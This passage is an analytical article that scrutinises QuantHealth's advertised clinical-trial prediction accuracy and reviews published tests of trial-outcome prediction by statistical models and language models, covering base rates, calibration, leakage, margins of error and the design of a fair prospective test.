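The 2024 figures appear to be averages, whereas "up to 90%" is a maximum, although the headline of the July 2025 release dropped the "up to". The maximum could be the accuracy in the best disease area, in the best phase, or among the model's highest-confidence predictions. In August 2024 the average was 85% and the best group scored 88%, so the company could already have advertised "up to 88%". G2's software listing, *Quanthealth Reviews*, gives 85% for over 350 trials, the same number that QuantHealth paired with "up to 90%". A product listing is weak evidence, but both figures would be correct if 85%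 were still the average. There is therefore no clear sign that accuracy has improved since 2024.

A model can easily reach a high score in its best disease area by luck. Suppose it is right 85% of the time in every area, and its developers test it on 15 trials in each of 23 areas. It has an 88% chance of getting all 15 right in at least one area, and the developers could then truthfully advertise accuracy of "up to 100%".

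The 2024 figures also apply to an older system. QuantHealth introduced its foundation model in May 2025 without giving an accuracy figure. The company hasn't said whether it reran the earlier simulations with the new model, so the total of 600 may combine predictions from several versions, while a customer would buy only the latest.

### What QuantHealth has published

In July 2025 QuantHealth said that third-party validation was under way with drug-company partners and through external peer review. No paper or independent report from either appears to have been published by December 2026. In an earlier interview with Drug Discovery and Development, Inbar accepted that the "onus is on us to prove" that the predictions work.

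QuantHealth claims to have passed a prospective test, the most demanding kind, in which the developer records each prediction before the trial's results exist, so the model can't have learned the answer. The company's undated web page, *Clinical Development*, has the heading "Prospectively Validated" and gives 85% accuracy on the primary endpoint, for predictions made before the results came out and without data from the sponsor. MTEC's directory entry, *QuantHealth*, repeats the claim and attributes it to the company.

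But the web page illustrates this with a single trial, IMvoke010, which tested the immunotherapy atezolizumab in patients already treated for head and neck cancer. The page shows graphs of the simulated and real results side by side but doesn't say when the company made its prediction. Atezolizumab was also on the market for other cancers, so this example is close to what Inbar called "the easy version" of the problem. The company's home page has one more comparison, for a multiple myeloma trial, but doesn't name the drug.

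In May 2026 QuantHealth described its model as "validated across more than 600 completed clinical trials". The company may have predicted some of those results in advance, but it hasn't said how many, so it is safest to assume that most were back-tests, in which the developer runs the model on trials that have finished.

Back-tests don't require waiting years for a result, and they can expose a bad model. If software can't reproduce past results even when its developers know them, there is little reason to trust its predictions. A good score is harder to interpret because the model may have had access to information that didn't exist when the trial began.

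### Accuracy and success rates

The only detailed breakdown comes from August 2024, when QuantHealth compared its accuracy with "national" rates. It called its Phase 2 result "59.1 percent better" because it had predicted 88% of results correctly and the national rate was 28.9%. In *QuantHealth's AI simulates 100+ clinical trials with 85% accuracy*, Buntz (2024) repeated the comparison without questioning it.

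The 88% is the share of predictions that were right, and the 28.9% is the share of drugs that succeeded in Phase 2, so the 59-point gap between them doesn't measure how much QuantHealth improves on simpler predictions. If the tested trials had the industry's mix of results, someone who predicted that every Phase 2 trial would fail would be right 71.1% of the time, and QuantHealth's gain over that would be 16.9 percentage points.

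More than half of drugs succeed in Phase 3, so the simplest forecast is success every time, which is right 57.8% of the time. This equals the success rate, so the advertised gain of 25.4 points is correct for Phase 3.

| Group | QuantHealth's accuracy | "National rate" of success | Always predicting the commoner result | Advertised gain | Gain over the simple forecast | Share of the simple forecast's errors removed |
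|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 | 88% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 59.1 points | 16.9 points | 58% |
| Phase 3 | 83.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 25.4 points | 25.4 points | 60% |
| Oncology | 88% | 29.7% | 70.3% | 58.3 points | 17.7 points | 60% |
| Immune and inflammation | 80% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 37.8 points | 22.2 points | 53% |
| Gastroenterology | 83% | 41.6% | 58.4% | 41.4 points | 24.6 points | 59% |
| Respiratory | 84% | 31.4% | 68.6% | 52.6 points | 15.4 points | 49% |

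The corrected gains would still be impressive if they held up for new trials. In 1,000 Phase 2 trials, the simple forecaster makes 289 errors and QuantHealth would make 120, fewer than half as many. QuantHealth's advantage is far larger in Phase 2 than in Phase 3 by the company's own comparison, but the share of errors removed (last column) is nearly the same in both phases.

All of this depends on the assumed success rate, because QuantHealth hasn't published how many of the tested trials succeeded. If half succeeded, the simple forecaster would score 50% and the model's gain would be larger. If 85% failed, the forecaster would score 85%, and a model with 85% overall accuracy would be no more accurate.

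The company gave no source for its national rates. Its figures for the two phases match those in the BIO study, which counted programmes that moved to the next stage rather than trials that succeeded, so the baselines in the table are approximate.

A stricter comparison would use everything known about a trial except the drug, since the disease, the endpoint and the type of control already help predict the result. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, built such a comparison from 7,207 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, by training one model on the full description of each trial and another on the same description without the name, type or description of the treatment. A standard machine learning model trained on the registry did slightly better with the drug hidden, so its accuracy with the full description didn't come from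 knowing about the drug.

Even with the drug's name hidden, a language model could still guess its class from the remaining text 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, so the test understates how much a model gains from knowing the treatment. QuantHealth could easily run the same test by simulating its 600 trials again without the drugs' descriptions.

### Two models with the same accuracy

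Accuracy gives equal weight to two kinds of error: predicting failure for a trial that succeeds and predicting success for a trial that fails. Of 1,000 typical Phase 2 trials, 289 succeed and 711 fail. A model that is 88% accurate gets 120 of them wrong, and those 120 errors could be any mix of the two kinds.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes correctly predicted | 254 | 173 |
| Successes missed | 35 | 116 |
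| Failures correctly predicted | 626 | 707 |
| Failures wrongly predicted to succeed | 85 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| When it predicts success, it is right | 75% (254 of 339) | 98% (173 of 177) |
| When it predicts failure, it is right | 95% (626 of 661) | 86% (707 of 823) |

The last two rows are the models' predictive values. An investor looking for a few drugs to back would prefer model B, whose predictions of success are almost always right. A drug company deciding whether to cancel trials would probably prefer A. If the company cancelled every trial that B predicted would fail, it would abandon 116 drugs that would have passed, or 40% of the successes.

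Predictive values also change with the base rate, even if the model itself doesn't. If *s* is the share of successes that the model identifies, *c* is the share of failures that it identifies, and *p* is the share of trials that succeed, then:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{predicted success}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Model A identifies about 88% of successes and 88% of failures. In Phase 2, where the success rate *p* is 28.9%, its predictions of success are right 75% of the time. In Phase 3, where *p* is 57.8%, they are right 91% of the time. For a group of drugs with only a 10% chance of success, the figure falls to 45%, so most drugs predicted to succeed would fail. A sponsor therefore can't apply a predictive value measured on one group of trials to another group with a different success rate.

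QuantHealth hasn't published any of these counts. An outsider who knows only the accuracy and the industry's success rate can't tell whether the software resembles A, B or something in between.

### Whether the probabilities are right

QuantHealth also sells estimates of the probability that a trial will succeed. Scoring these as right or wrong requires a cut-off, often 50%, above which an estimate counts as a prediction of success. This discards most of the information, because forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as correct if the trial succeeds.

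A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose that a model gives 100 trials a 90% chance each and 70 succeed. Its accuracy is 70%, which would have been the same if it had given every trial a 70% chance, but a sponsor who relied on the 90% would have been far too confident. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), does distinguish the two. Lower is better:

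- With forecasts of 90%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25
- With forecasts of 70%: 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gave every Phase 2 trial a 28.9% chance of success would be well calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between drugs. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.205 (0.289 × 0.711), so a useful Phase 2 model has to score lower.

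In July 2025 QuantHealth said that a redesigned Phase 2 trial had a predicted probability of success 2.8 times as high as the original. If the redesign raised the probability from 10% to 28%, both versions would count as predicted failures with a 50% cut-off. Customers could not then tell from the software's yes-or-no accuracy, however high, whether the improvement was real.

Predictions of effect size need a similar check. Koyun asked language models for ranges that should contain the real difference between the arms 90% of the time. The ranges from the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, contained it only about 70% of the time. The registry-trained model came much closer to 90%, but its ranges were around 60 percentage points wide, too wide to help a sponsor with most decisions. A developer should therefore publish both how often its ranges contain the real difference and how wide they are.

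### The margin of error

Even with a perfectly fair test, 100 trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent trials, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 trials and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is 7 percentage points, which gives a range from 78% to 92%. All the accuracy figures QuantHealth has published since January 2024 fall inside that range, so chance could explain the entire difference between 85% and 90%. With 600 trials and an accuracy of 90%, the margin would shrink to 2.4 points.

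The margins of error for individual disease areas are much wider. QuantHealth didn't say how many of the 100 or so trials were in oncology. If there were 25, its 88% accuracy would mean 22 correct predictions, and a method suited to small samples gives a range from about 70% to 96%. Predicting failure every time would be at least as accurate as the low end of that range.

The formula also assumes that each trial is an independent test. Drug companies often run several trials of one drug, and a model that predicts the drug's effect correctly will tend to get all of them right. If 100 trials covered only 40 drugs, the real margin could be closer to 9 points than 7. Koyun dealt with a similar problem, several comparisons from a single trial, by treating each trial as one unit when calculating the uncertainty.

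Including more trials will narrow a wide margin of error, whether the test is sound or flawed, but it won't correct a test in which the model had access to the results it was meant to predict.

### How the answer can reach the model

Leakage can make a model look more accurate than it is. For example, a model that would be right 75% of the time on new trials might have already learned the results of 40% of the trials in a back-test. If it gets all of those right and 75% of the rest, its score will be 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%.

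The most direct way a trial's result could reach the model is through the training data. In January 2024 QuantHealth listed clinical trial data among its training sources, and its home page advertises curated results from 180,000 trials. Using old trials to predict new ones is sensible, but for a back-test the developer has to remove the trial in question from the training data, along with any later study, review or press release that reveals its result. QuantHealth may well do this, but it hasn't described how.

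Patient records can reveal a trial's result less obviously. Pharmacies mostly dispense approved drugs, so a drug that appears in millions of insurance claims must have done well in its trials, while a drug that failed has hardly any records. If a developer trains a model on claims up to 2024 and then tests it on a trial from 2015, the model could do well just by learning that drugs with many users tend to succeed. That rule is useless for a new drug, which has no users yet. A knowledge graph has the same weakness if somebody added a link between the drug and the disease after the trial succeeded.

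Leakage can also come from the people who build the model. According to the company's account in Frost & Sullivan's business award write-up, *Entrepreneurial Company of the Year* (2024), QuantHealth had validated its technology on over 80 trials and took one to two months to build a model for each. During that time the team would have to decide which patients to include, which proxy to use for a missing endpoint and when to stop making adjustments. A team that knows how the trial ended may, without intending to cheat, keep adjusting the simulation until it matches the result. The newer foundation model may need less work for each trial, which would reduce this problem.

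Sponsors often edit a trial's registry entry when they post results, and Koyun found that the posted descriptions of patient groups could include words that revealed the outcome. Koyun therefore gave the models a version of the prompt with only the fields registered for the protocol. With that version, telling Claude Sonnet 5 about the treatment reduced its error by 20%, compared with 27% when the prompt included the posted descriptions. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction leakage would produce.

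A developer can prevent most of this by testing the model using only the patient records, graph links and trial results that existed before the trial began, and by fixing every modelling choice before looking at the outcome. This is expensive because the model must be retrained for different dates. It can also leave few trials to test. Koyun's main test set had 878 comparisons, but only 217 of them, from 152 trials, were recent enough to rule out that an open language model from 2024 had seen the results, and none were recent enough to rule this out for Claude Sonnet 5.

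### Which trials count, and what counts as correct

A developer that chooses the test trials can raise its accuracy score without improving the model. QuantHealth described its first 100 trials as "successfully simulated", and it is unclear whether it left out any unsuccessful simulations. If a company predicted 85 of 100 trials correctly but had excluded 20 difficult ones, of which it would have predicted 10 correctly, its accuracy on all 120 would be 79%.

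A back-test can only include trials with public results, so some selection is unavoidable. Koyun notes that sponsors post results for only a minority of the trials that are due to report them, and that compliance varies by type of sponsor. Trials in diseases that are well documented in insurance claims are also easier to simulate, so they may be overrepresented.

Leaving out difficult trials can be legitimate if the developer states the rule beforehand. When Koyun kept only the quarter of predictions for which Claude Sonnet 5 gave the narrowest ranges, the average error fell from 9.8 percentage points to 3.9. A sponsor might buy a model that is very accurate on a quarter of trials and makes no predictions for the rest, but it would need to know that its own trial had a three-in-four chance of being left out.

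Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard trials. Of the 350 trials in the July 2025 announcement, 168 were in Phase 2 and 110 tested first-in-class drugs. These counts show that QuantHealth has attempted hard cases, but they don't measure its accuracy on them. If its overall accuracy were 90%, it would have made 35 errors. If all 35 were in first-in-class trials, its accuracy would be 68% on those trials and 100% on the rest. QuantHealth's main selling point is its ability to predict the effects of new drugs, so its accuracy on first-in-class trials is probably the most useful figure it could add.

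Checking the claim would also require a suitable baseline. QuantHealth says that only 8% of first-in-class submissions in 2023 and 2024 won approval. Approval isn't the same as a positive trial, but if the trials failed nearly as often, predicting failure every time would be right about 90% of the time.

The definition of a correct prediction can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a simulation gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.97) and the real trial gives 0.88 (0.74 to 1.05). The simulation predicted a statistically significant benefit and the trial didn't find one, so the prediction was wrong about whether the trial would succeed. But it was right about the direction of the effect, and its estimate falls inside the real trial's interval. A developer could count it as correct under either of the last two standards.

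QuantHealth has at different times described its accuracy figures using the terms "the binary endpoint metric", "the primary endpoint" and "predictive accuracy". These may all refer to the same standard. If they don't, the figures from different years aren't comparable.

### What a fair test would look like

A prospective test would avoid most of these problems, and QuantHealth could run one with any independent group that was willing to hold its predictions. It might work like this:

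1. The independent group writes a rule that selects the trials, such as every Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial in five named diseases that is due to finish in the next 18 months. QuantHealth doesn't choose.
2. QuantHealth freezes one version of its model and uses it for every trial on the list.
3. For each trial, it submits a probability of meeting the registered primary endpoint and an estimate of the effect, with a range. The group stores these with a date and doesn't allow changes.
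4. The group records competing forecasts at the same time, including the success rate for that phase and disease, a simple statistical model, and QuantHealth's own model with the drug hidden.
5. Both sides agree in advance on how to treat trials that stop early, change their endpoint or never report.
6. When the results are in, the group publishes every prediction, the counts of each kind of error, the Brier scores and a separate score for first-in-class drugs.

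The number of trials needed depends mostly on the competing forecast. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model's accuracy *p₁* is better than a baseline *p₀*, the test needs roughly this many trials:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

If QuantHealth's true accuracy is 85% and the baseline is 71.1%, about 73 trials would be enough for the test. If a simple statistical model could reach 80%, the test would need about 470. QuantHealth has added some 250 trials to its total since July 2025, so running the simulations shouldn't cause much delay. Waiting for the real trials to finish would take longer, but choosing trials close to their end would shorten the wait.

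Another company has shown that recording predictions in advance is practical. In July 2026, Copenhagen-based BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. It was right about five of the six that had reported results by October, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Six trials are far too few to measure accuracy, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%. One of the five correct forecasts was of a "weak clinical benefit", which is harder to mark as right or wrong than a prediction that a trial will meet its endpoint. Still, Reuters had the forecasts before the results came out, which rules out leakage.

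A drug company considering buying simulations can test QuantHealth's predictions itself, without waiting for a public test. It can give QuantHealth the protocols of finished trials whose results it has never released, ask for predictions and compare them with the results. This is technically a back-test, but the model can't have learned results that nobody outside the company has seen. Frost & Sullivan says new customers often begin with a pilot that includes "proof of technology exercises", which would be a natural time to run this test.

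One sponsor will rarely have enough such trials to confirm or refute the claim. If QuantHealth predicted nine out of ten correctly, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Several sponsors could pool their results and publish only the combined counts, which would keep the individual trials confidential.

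## What published tests of trial prediction have found

QuantHealth has published too little to show how predictable trials are, but other groups have described their tests in detail. Most of their models make predictions from what happened in earlier trials, without simulating patients. They take details of a trial, such as its disease, drug and entry rules, and estimate the probability of a label such as "success".

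### The first models

In 2019 Andrew Lo and colleagues at MIT trained a model on several thousand drug-disease pairs to predict which would win approval. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* gives the model's AUC as 78% to 81% and lists trial results among its main predictors. Such a model can help an investor who has already seen a Phase 2 result, but not a sponsor deciding whether to run the Phase 2 trial. In 2021 two teams in an internal Novartis competition outperformed the MIT model, with AUCs of 88% and 84% against its 78%.

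*HINT* (2021), which Fu and colleagues published in a journal in 2022, predicts whether a trial will meet its primary endpoint. It uses the drug's molecular structure, disease codes and the protocol text. The team also built TOP, a public dataset for testing such models. *PyTDC* (2025) describes a later version of TOP with 17,538 trials, 57% of them successful. Every training trial ended before 1 January 2014 and every test trial started after that date, so the model can't learn from later trials.

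The same review gives HINT's F1 scores as 0.665 in Phase 1, 0.620 in Phase 2 and 0.847 in Phase 3. The F1 score combines precision, the share of predicted successes that do succeed, with recall, the share of real successes that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Predicting success for every trial gives perfect recall and a precision equal to the success rate. *PyTrial* (2023) gives success rates in TOP of 56%, 50% and 68% for Phases 1, 2 and 3, so this rule would have F1 scores of about 0.72, 0.67 and 0.81. If the test trials had the same mix of successes and failures, HINT did worse than the rule in Phases 1 and 2 and only slightly better in Phase 3.

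A method can even get a high F1 score while ranking trials no better than chance. In Wizwand's *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction on TOP (Phase III)*, a table of results from several methods, logistic regression has a slightly higher F1 score than HINT (0.839 against 0.834). But its AUC is 50.5%, about what chance would give, while HINT's is 56.1%.

A system called SPOT superseded HINT in 2023. It groups trials by topic and follows each topic over time. This approach improved a related ranking measure by 21.5% for Phase 1 trials but only 5.5% for Phase 3 trials.

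Also in 2023, Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, published inClinico, which predicts whether a drug will move from Phase 2 to Phase 3. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, its inputs include the trial's design, the molecule and biological data on the drug's target, and Insilico trained it on more than 55,000 trials that began before 2018. In an early prospective test, Insilico also published date-stamped forecasts for a small number of Phase 2 trials and reported that 79% of its forecasts were right for the trials that had results.

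Insilico Medicine has since turned to small language models. It says that further training let one with 4 billion parameters outperform OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 at predicting trial outcomes in some scenarios.

Wizwand's *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction on Clinical Trials (Phase 2)* ranks methods that predict different outcomes, so it doesn't show which method is best. It puts inClinico first with an AUC of 88% for predicting a move to the next phase, ahead of the MIT model at 78% for predicting approval and HINT at 65% for predicting whether a trial meets its primary endpoint.

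### TrialBench and simple baselines

*TrialBench* (2024) is a collection of 23 datasets for eight prediction tasks, including approval, side effects and whether patients will drop out. Its dropout model is 90.7% accurate for Phase 3 trials, but predicting dropouts every time would be just as accurate, because the model's precision and recall imply that about 91% of those trials had dropouts.

TrialBench also has a harder task, in which a model must predict whether a trial will succeed or will fail because of recruitment, safety or efficacy. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) compared several methods on it. In Phase 3, TrialBench's own model had an AUC of 55.0%, HINT 47.4% and logistic regression 62.1%. Logistic regression, the simplest of the three, also beat the other two in every other phase.

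*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that its text model's forecast was closer to the result than the industry's average success rate in 64% of Phase 3 trials. The forecast was closer than the average in the paper's own data in only 48%. A sponsor that knew the average for that group of trials could therefore have done about as well in Phase 3 by giving every trial that probability.

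### Language models and search agents

An early test by Yu (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o identified most of the successful trials but was poor at recognising failures, and worse at it than HINT. A language model that predicts success for most trials would give a sponsor few useful warnings.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) was a more careful test of language models, using trials whose results were not yet public. The models received each trial's description, its entry rules and one outcome measure. Most questions asked whether the treatment would do significantly better than the control on that measure. The Winter 2025 test set has 314 trials with no public results by 31 January 2025, and the Summer 2025 set has 240 with none by 31 August. The researchers trained simpler models on 7,292 other trials, most of which had started before 2020.

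To confirm that the results weren't already public, the researchers ran automated searches of the web and medical databases, then checked 50 trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each. They found no early results for 49. They removed the other trial because its lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of positive and negative results that were predicted correctly. Always predicting the same result scores 50%.

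| Method | Beats the control? Winter | Beats the control? Summer | Meets the endpoint? Winter | Meets the endpoint? Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.8% | 61.6% | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.9% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| o3-mini | 68.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini with web search | 68.1% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
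| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar trials | 69.6% | 74.1% | 81.9% | 62.7% |

The language models had some skill. The best one scored about 74% in the summer set at predicting whether a drug would beat its control, roughly six points above a small neural network. But the neural network beat all of the language models in that set at predicting whether a trial would meet its endpoint. These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

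Claude Opus 4.5's endpoint score was 22 points lower on the summer trials than on the winter ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training data ran to August 2025 and so could have included results from the winter trials. That may have contributed, but GPT-5's score fell by 19 points, and the researchers don't list GPT-5 as possibly contaminated. Most of the fall probably has another cause, such as harder questions in the summer set.

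Wang and colleagues also gave the models the results of about 15 similar finished trials for each question. This usually helped a little. When it made the answer worse, the similar trials were mostly relevant, but the model had missed an important difference. In one case, a small model using web search found a trial called MARVEL and used it to predict the result of another, MIRACLE, but did not account for MIRACLE enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded.

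With web search, o3-mini could take up to 25 steps, using only pages from before the cut-off date. The results were mixed. On questions with three possible answers (better, worse or no different), its summer score rose from 59.8% to 92.8%, but there were only about 50 such questions. Its winter score rose by only four points. The searches sometimes found unexpected evidence, such as a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial. The smaller models wasted many of their searches looking for unpublished results.

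Training a model to search may work better than just giving it a search tool. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model became more accurate while searching an average of 2.25 times per question instead of 3.8, and its calibration error fell by 31%. The method is promising, but the questions weren't about clinical trials, so the results don't show that it works for drugs.

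### Why the scores differ so much

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, reports a much higher score. Claude Opus 5.5 used registry entries to predict whether 675 Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, with an AUC of 92.3%. But a trial that finishes and finds the drug ineffective still counts as completed. Of the 2,366 trials in the full dataset, 434 stopped early. The stated reason was lack of efficacy for only 15.7% of these and recruitment problems for 28.1%. A sponsor could use such a forecast to spot a trial that will struggle to find patients, but not to judge whether the drug works.

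Changing how a dataset defines success can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Logistic regression had an AUC of 50.5% on TOP's Phase 3 trials. Wizwand's *Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction on CTOD (Phase III)* lists an AUC of 69.3% for it on CTOD, a dataset that assigns success labels automatically from several kinds of indirect evidence. CTOD also contains different trials, so the labels may not explain the whole gain.

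A model's inputs can also contain information about the outcome that wasn't available before the trial. Once a trial ends, ClinicalTrials.gov replaces the planned number of patients with the actual number, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. Fezzi found a median of 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. A standard model built from decision trees had an AUC of 71.6% with the actual number and 55.6% without it. The planned number, the only one a sponsor would have before the trial, was not useful for prediction.

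How researchers divide trials between training and testing also affects a model's score. A random split can put one trial of a drug in the training set and another in the test set, and it can let a model use trials from 2020 to predict one from 2015. In Fezzi's data, a simple text model scored 66.7% with a random split but less than 60% when Fezzi divided the trials by date or kept each drug's trials together.

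Splitting the data by date doesn't stop a language model from using what it learned about the trials before the study began. Fezzi removed the title and registry number from each entry and asked the models to identify the trial. Claude gave the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, which it could not have guessed from the design. Given only the title and number, it predicted completion almost as well as with the full design (88.7% against 89.9%, with the number of patients withheld in both cases).

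Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Use Provided Evidence or Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge?*, found a related problem. Language models could classify 250 published cancer trials as successes or failures better than chance from the trials' titles alone.

Fezzi also ran a stricter test on 136 other cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, when GPT-5.5's training data ended. Every language model scored lower on these trials.

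| Model | AUC on the 675 original trials | AUC on the 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.8% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.6% | 57.4% |
| Decision trees | 55.6% | 56.6% |

Claude's 72.2% is clearly better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.6% to 80.4%, but it is far below 92.3%. Lost memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later trials may also have been harder to predict. Claude's training data ran until June 2026, so it could have included the results of 93 of the 136 trials. Claude scored only 67.9% on those and 82.4% on the 43 that ended later, although the second figure is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 had stopped early. If memory were the main source of Claude's skill, it should have scored higher on the 93 trials than on the later ones.

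DeepSeek's probabilities were also badly calibrated. It forecast exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the original trials, and its Brier score was worse than that of a constant forecast.

### Experts and markets

A model with modest skill could still be useful if the people planning a trial predict its outcome badly. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked 740 lead investigators about their own trials within seven months of registration. The investigators tended to overestimate the chances of getting a positive result, recruiting enough patients and finishing on time. Only 16.7% of the people contacted replied. Investigators also have reasons to be hopeful about their own trials, so independent experts might do better. No published study appears to have compared a model with experts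 on the same set of trials.

Forecasts can also be compared with share prices, because investors lose money if they are too optimistic. BioinvestGPT, the Danish company that gave Reuters its forecasts in advance, correctly predicted two failures that hurt share prices, those of Novartis' del-desiran and Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab. Gardner (2026) reports in *Novo setback casts doubt on a new way to treat heart disease* that ziltivekimab's failure also hurt the shares of other companies whose heart drugs target inflammation.

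A company's share price can fall after a failed trial even if investors had thought failure more likely than success. Novartis shares fell 11% after the del-desiran result. If success would have raised them by 5%, a fair price beforehand would imply a 69% chance of success, because the expected gain (0.69 × 5%) then equals the expected loss (0.31 × 11%). If success would have raised them by 15%, the implied chance would be only 42%. Comparing a model with the market properly would require estimating both movements before the result.

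BioinvestGPT's one error among the six known results concerned pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a cholesterol-carrying particle called lipoprotein(a). *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a fuller text of the Reuters story on KSL, reports that BioinvestGPT predicted success but the drug failed to reduce heart attacks and strokes. The company's co-founder said its model had not included inherited differences in the size of the particle. This explanation may be right, but it was offered after a single failure and needs testing on other drugs.

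BioinvestGPT has predicted failure for several trials whose results are still pending: two Phase 3 lupus trials of Biogen's litifilimab, and Phase 2 trials of Takeda's zasocitinib in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. A Biogen executive told Reuters that algorithms trained on past results could be prone to predicting failure in lupus, where only two biologic drugs have won approval. BioinvestGPT says it simulates the biology, so the criticism may not apply to its method, but its lupus forecasts still have to be more accurate than simply predicting that every trial will fail. On 4 December 2026, pb.pl's *Kasandryczne prognozy dla AstraZeneki i Novo Nordisku. AI przewiduje niepowodzenie badań* reported that the company had disclosed forecasts for another ten trials by AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and other Nordic companies. If all of these trials produce results, the company's public record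 will grow from six trials to about 20.

### Tests that simulate patients

A patient simulation can predict both whether a trial will succeed and the size of the drug's effect. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint on VESALIUS-CV, a trial that compared the cholesterol drug evolocumab with a placebo. The preprint is probably QuantHealth's, because one author, E. Barash, shares a name with the company's head of machine learning, and the method combines patient records with a knowledge graph. Beasley also says that QuantHealth has published simulations of trials in ulcerative colitis and of a cholesterol drug.

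The simulation predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for major cardiovascular events, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.87. The trial's report, *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke*, gives 0.75, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.86. For a wider set of events, the trial's ratio was 0.81. The simulation matched the trial well, and it is more informative than the single example on QuantHealth's website because it gives a predicted effect with a range.

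According to Yesil Science, the researchers finalized the model before the results came out. But the preprint appeared almost 11 months after Patient Care Online (2025) reported, on 2 October 2025, that the trial had met its main endpoints. Unless an outside group held a dated copy of the forecast, readers have to trust the researchers about the timing.

Evolocumab was also an unusually easy drug to simulate. Regulators first approved it in 2015, and researchers had already studied it in more than 57,000 patients. In 2017 the large FOURIER trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for a similar set of events in patients who already had cardiovascular disease. Using that figure to predict the VESALIUS-CV result would have given an error of 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the simulation. The match is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for a first-in-class drug.

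The preprint also includes back-tests on 22 cardiovascular trials, with 24 comparisons between arms. The model's predictions of success had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 score of 0.83. Predicting success every time would give the same F1 score if 71% of the comparisons were successes, and 0.67 if half were. A sponsor would therefore learn more about the model's skill from the number of successes than from the F1 score.

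### What a trial designer can learn

A model that predicts labels can help a company with 50 planned trials decide which to examine first, but it is much less suited to improving a protocol. In Fezzi's tests, leaving out the entry rules lowered the language models' AUCs by less than three points, so their forecasts depended very little on one of the main things a designer can change. Even if rewriting a rule raised the forecast, this might only mean that trials with similar wording had tended to succeed, perhaps because better-funded sponsors ran them.

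*ClinicalReTrial* uses software agents to redesign trials and a predictive model to score the new designs. With a model that ranks trials only slightly better than chance, most of the apparent improvement could come from picking designs that the model happened to overrate.

Simulations address a trial designer's questions more directly. Unlearn, which sells them, gives the example of a cancer trial that could enrol everyone with a mutation in the KRAS gene or only those with the G12C version. A simulation can estimate how the rate of deaths or relapses would differ between the two groups, and how many patients each trial would need. The designer can also inspect and change the assumptions behind these estimates, such as the size of the drug's effect.

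A sponsor can also use the two methods together. If a simulation gives a trial a 70% chance of success and a model based on similar trials gives it 25%, the sponsor should check whether the simulation uses information about the drug that justifies the difference. Good Phase 2 data or strong genetic evidence might be enough. If the higher figure comes mainly from an assumed effect, the sponsor should rerun the simulation with a smaller effect before relying on it.

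## Working out what a simulation is worth

A forecast earns money for a sponsor only if it changes a decision, such as whether to run a trial or how to design it. Its value depends on how often the new decision is better, what the trial costs and how much the drug is worth. Two sponsors could therefore reasonably pay very different prices for the same simulation.

### Cancelling trials on a model's advice

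Suppose a sponsor can run any number of Phase 2 trials at $40 million each, and a success is worth $200 million (the expected profit from the drug minus the remaining development costs). If 28.9% of the trials succeed, running every one earns an average of 0.289 × $200 million − $40 million = $17.8 million per trial.

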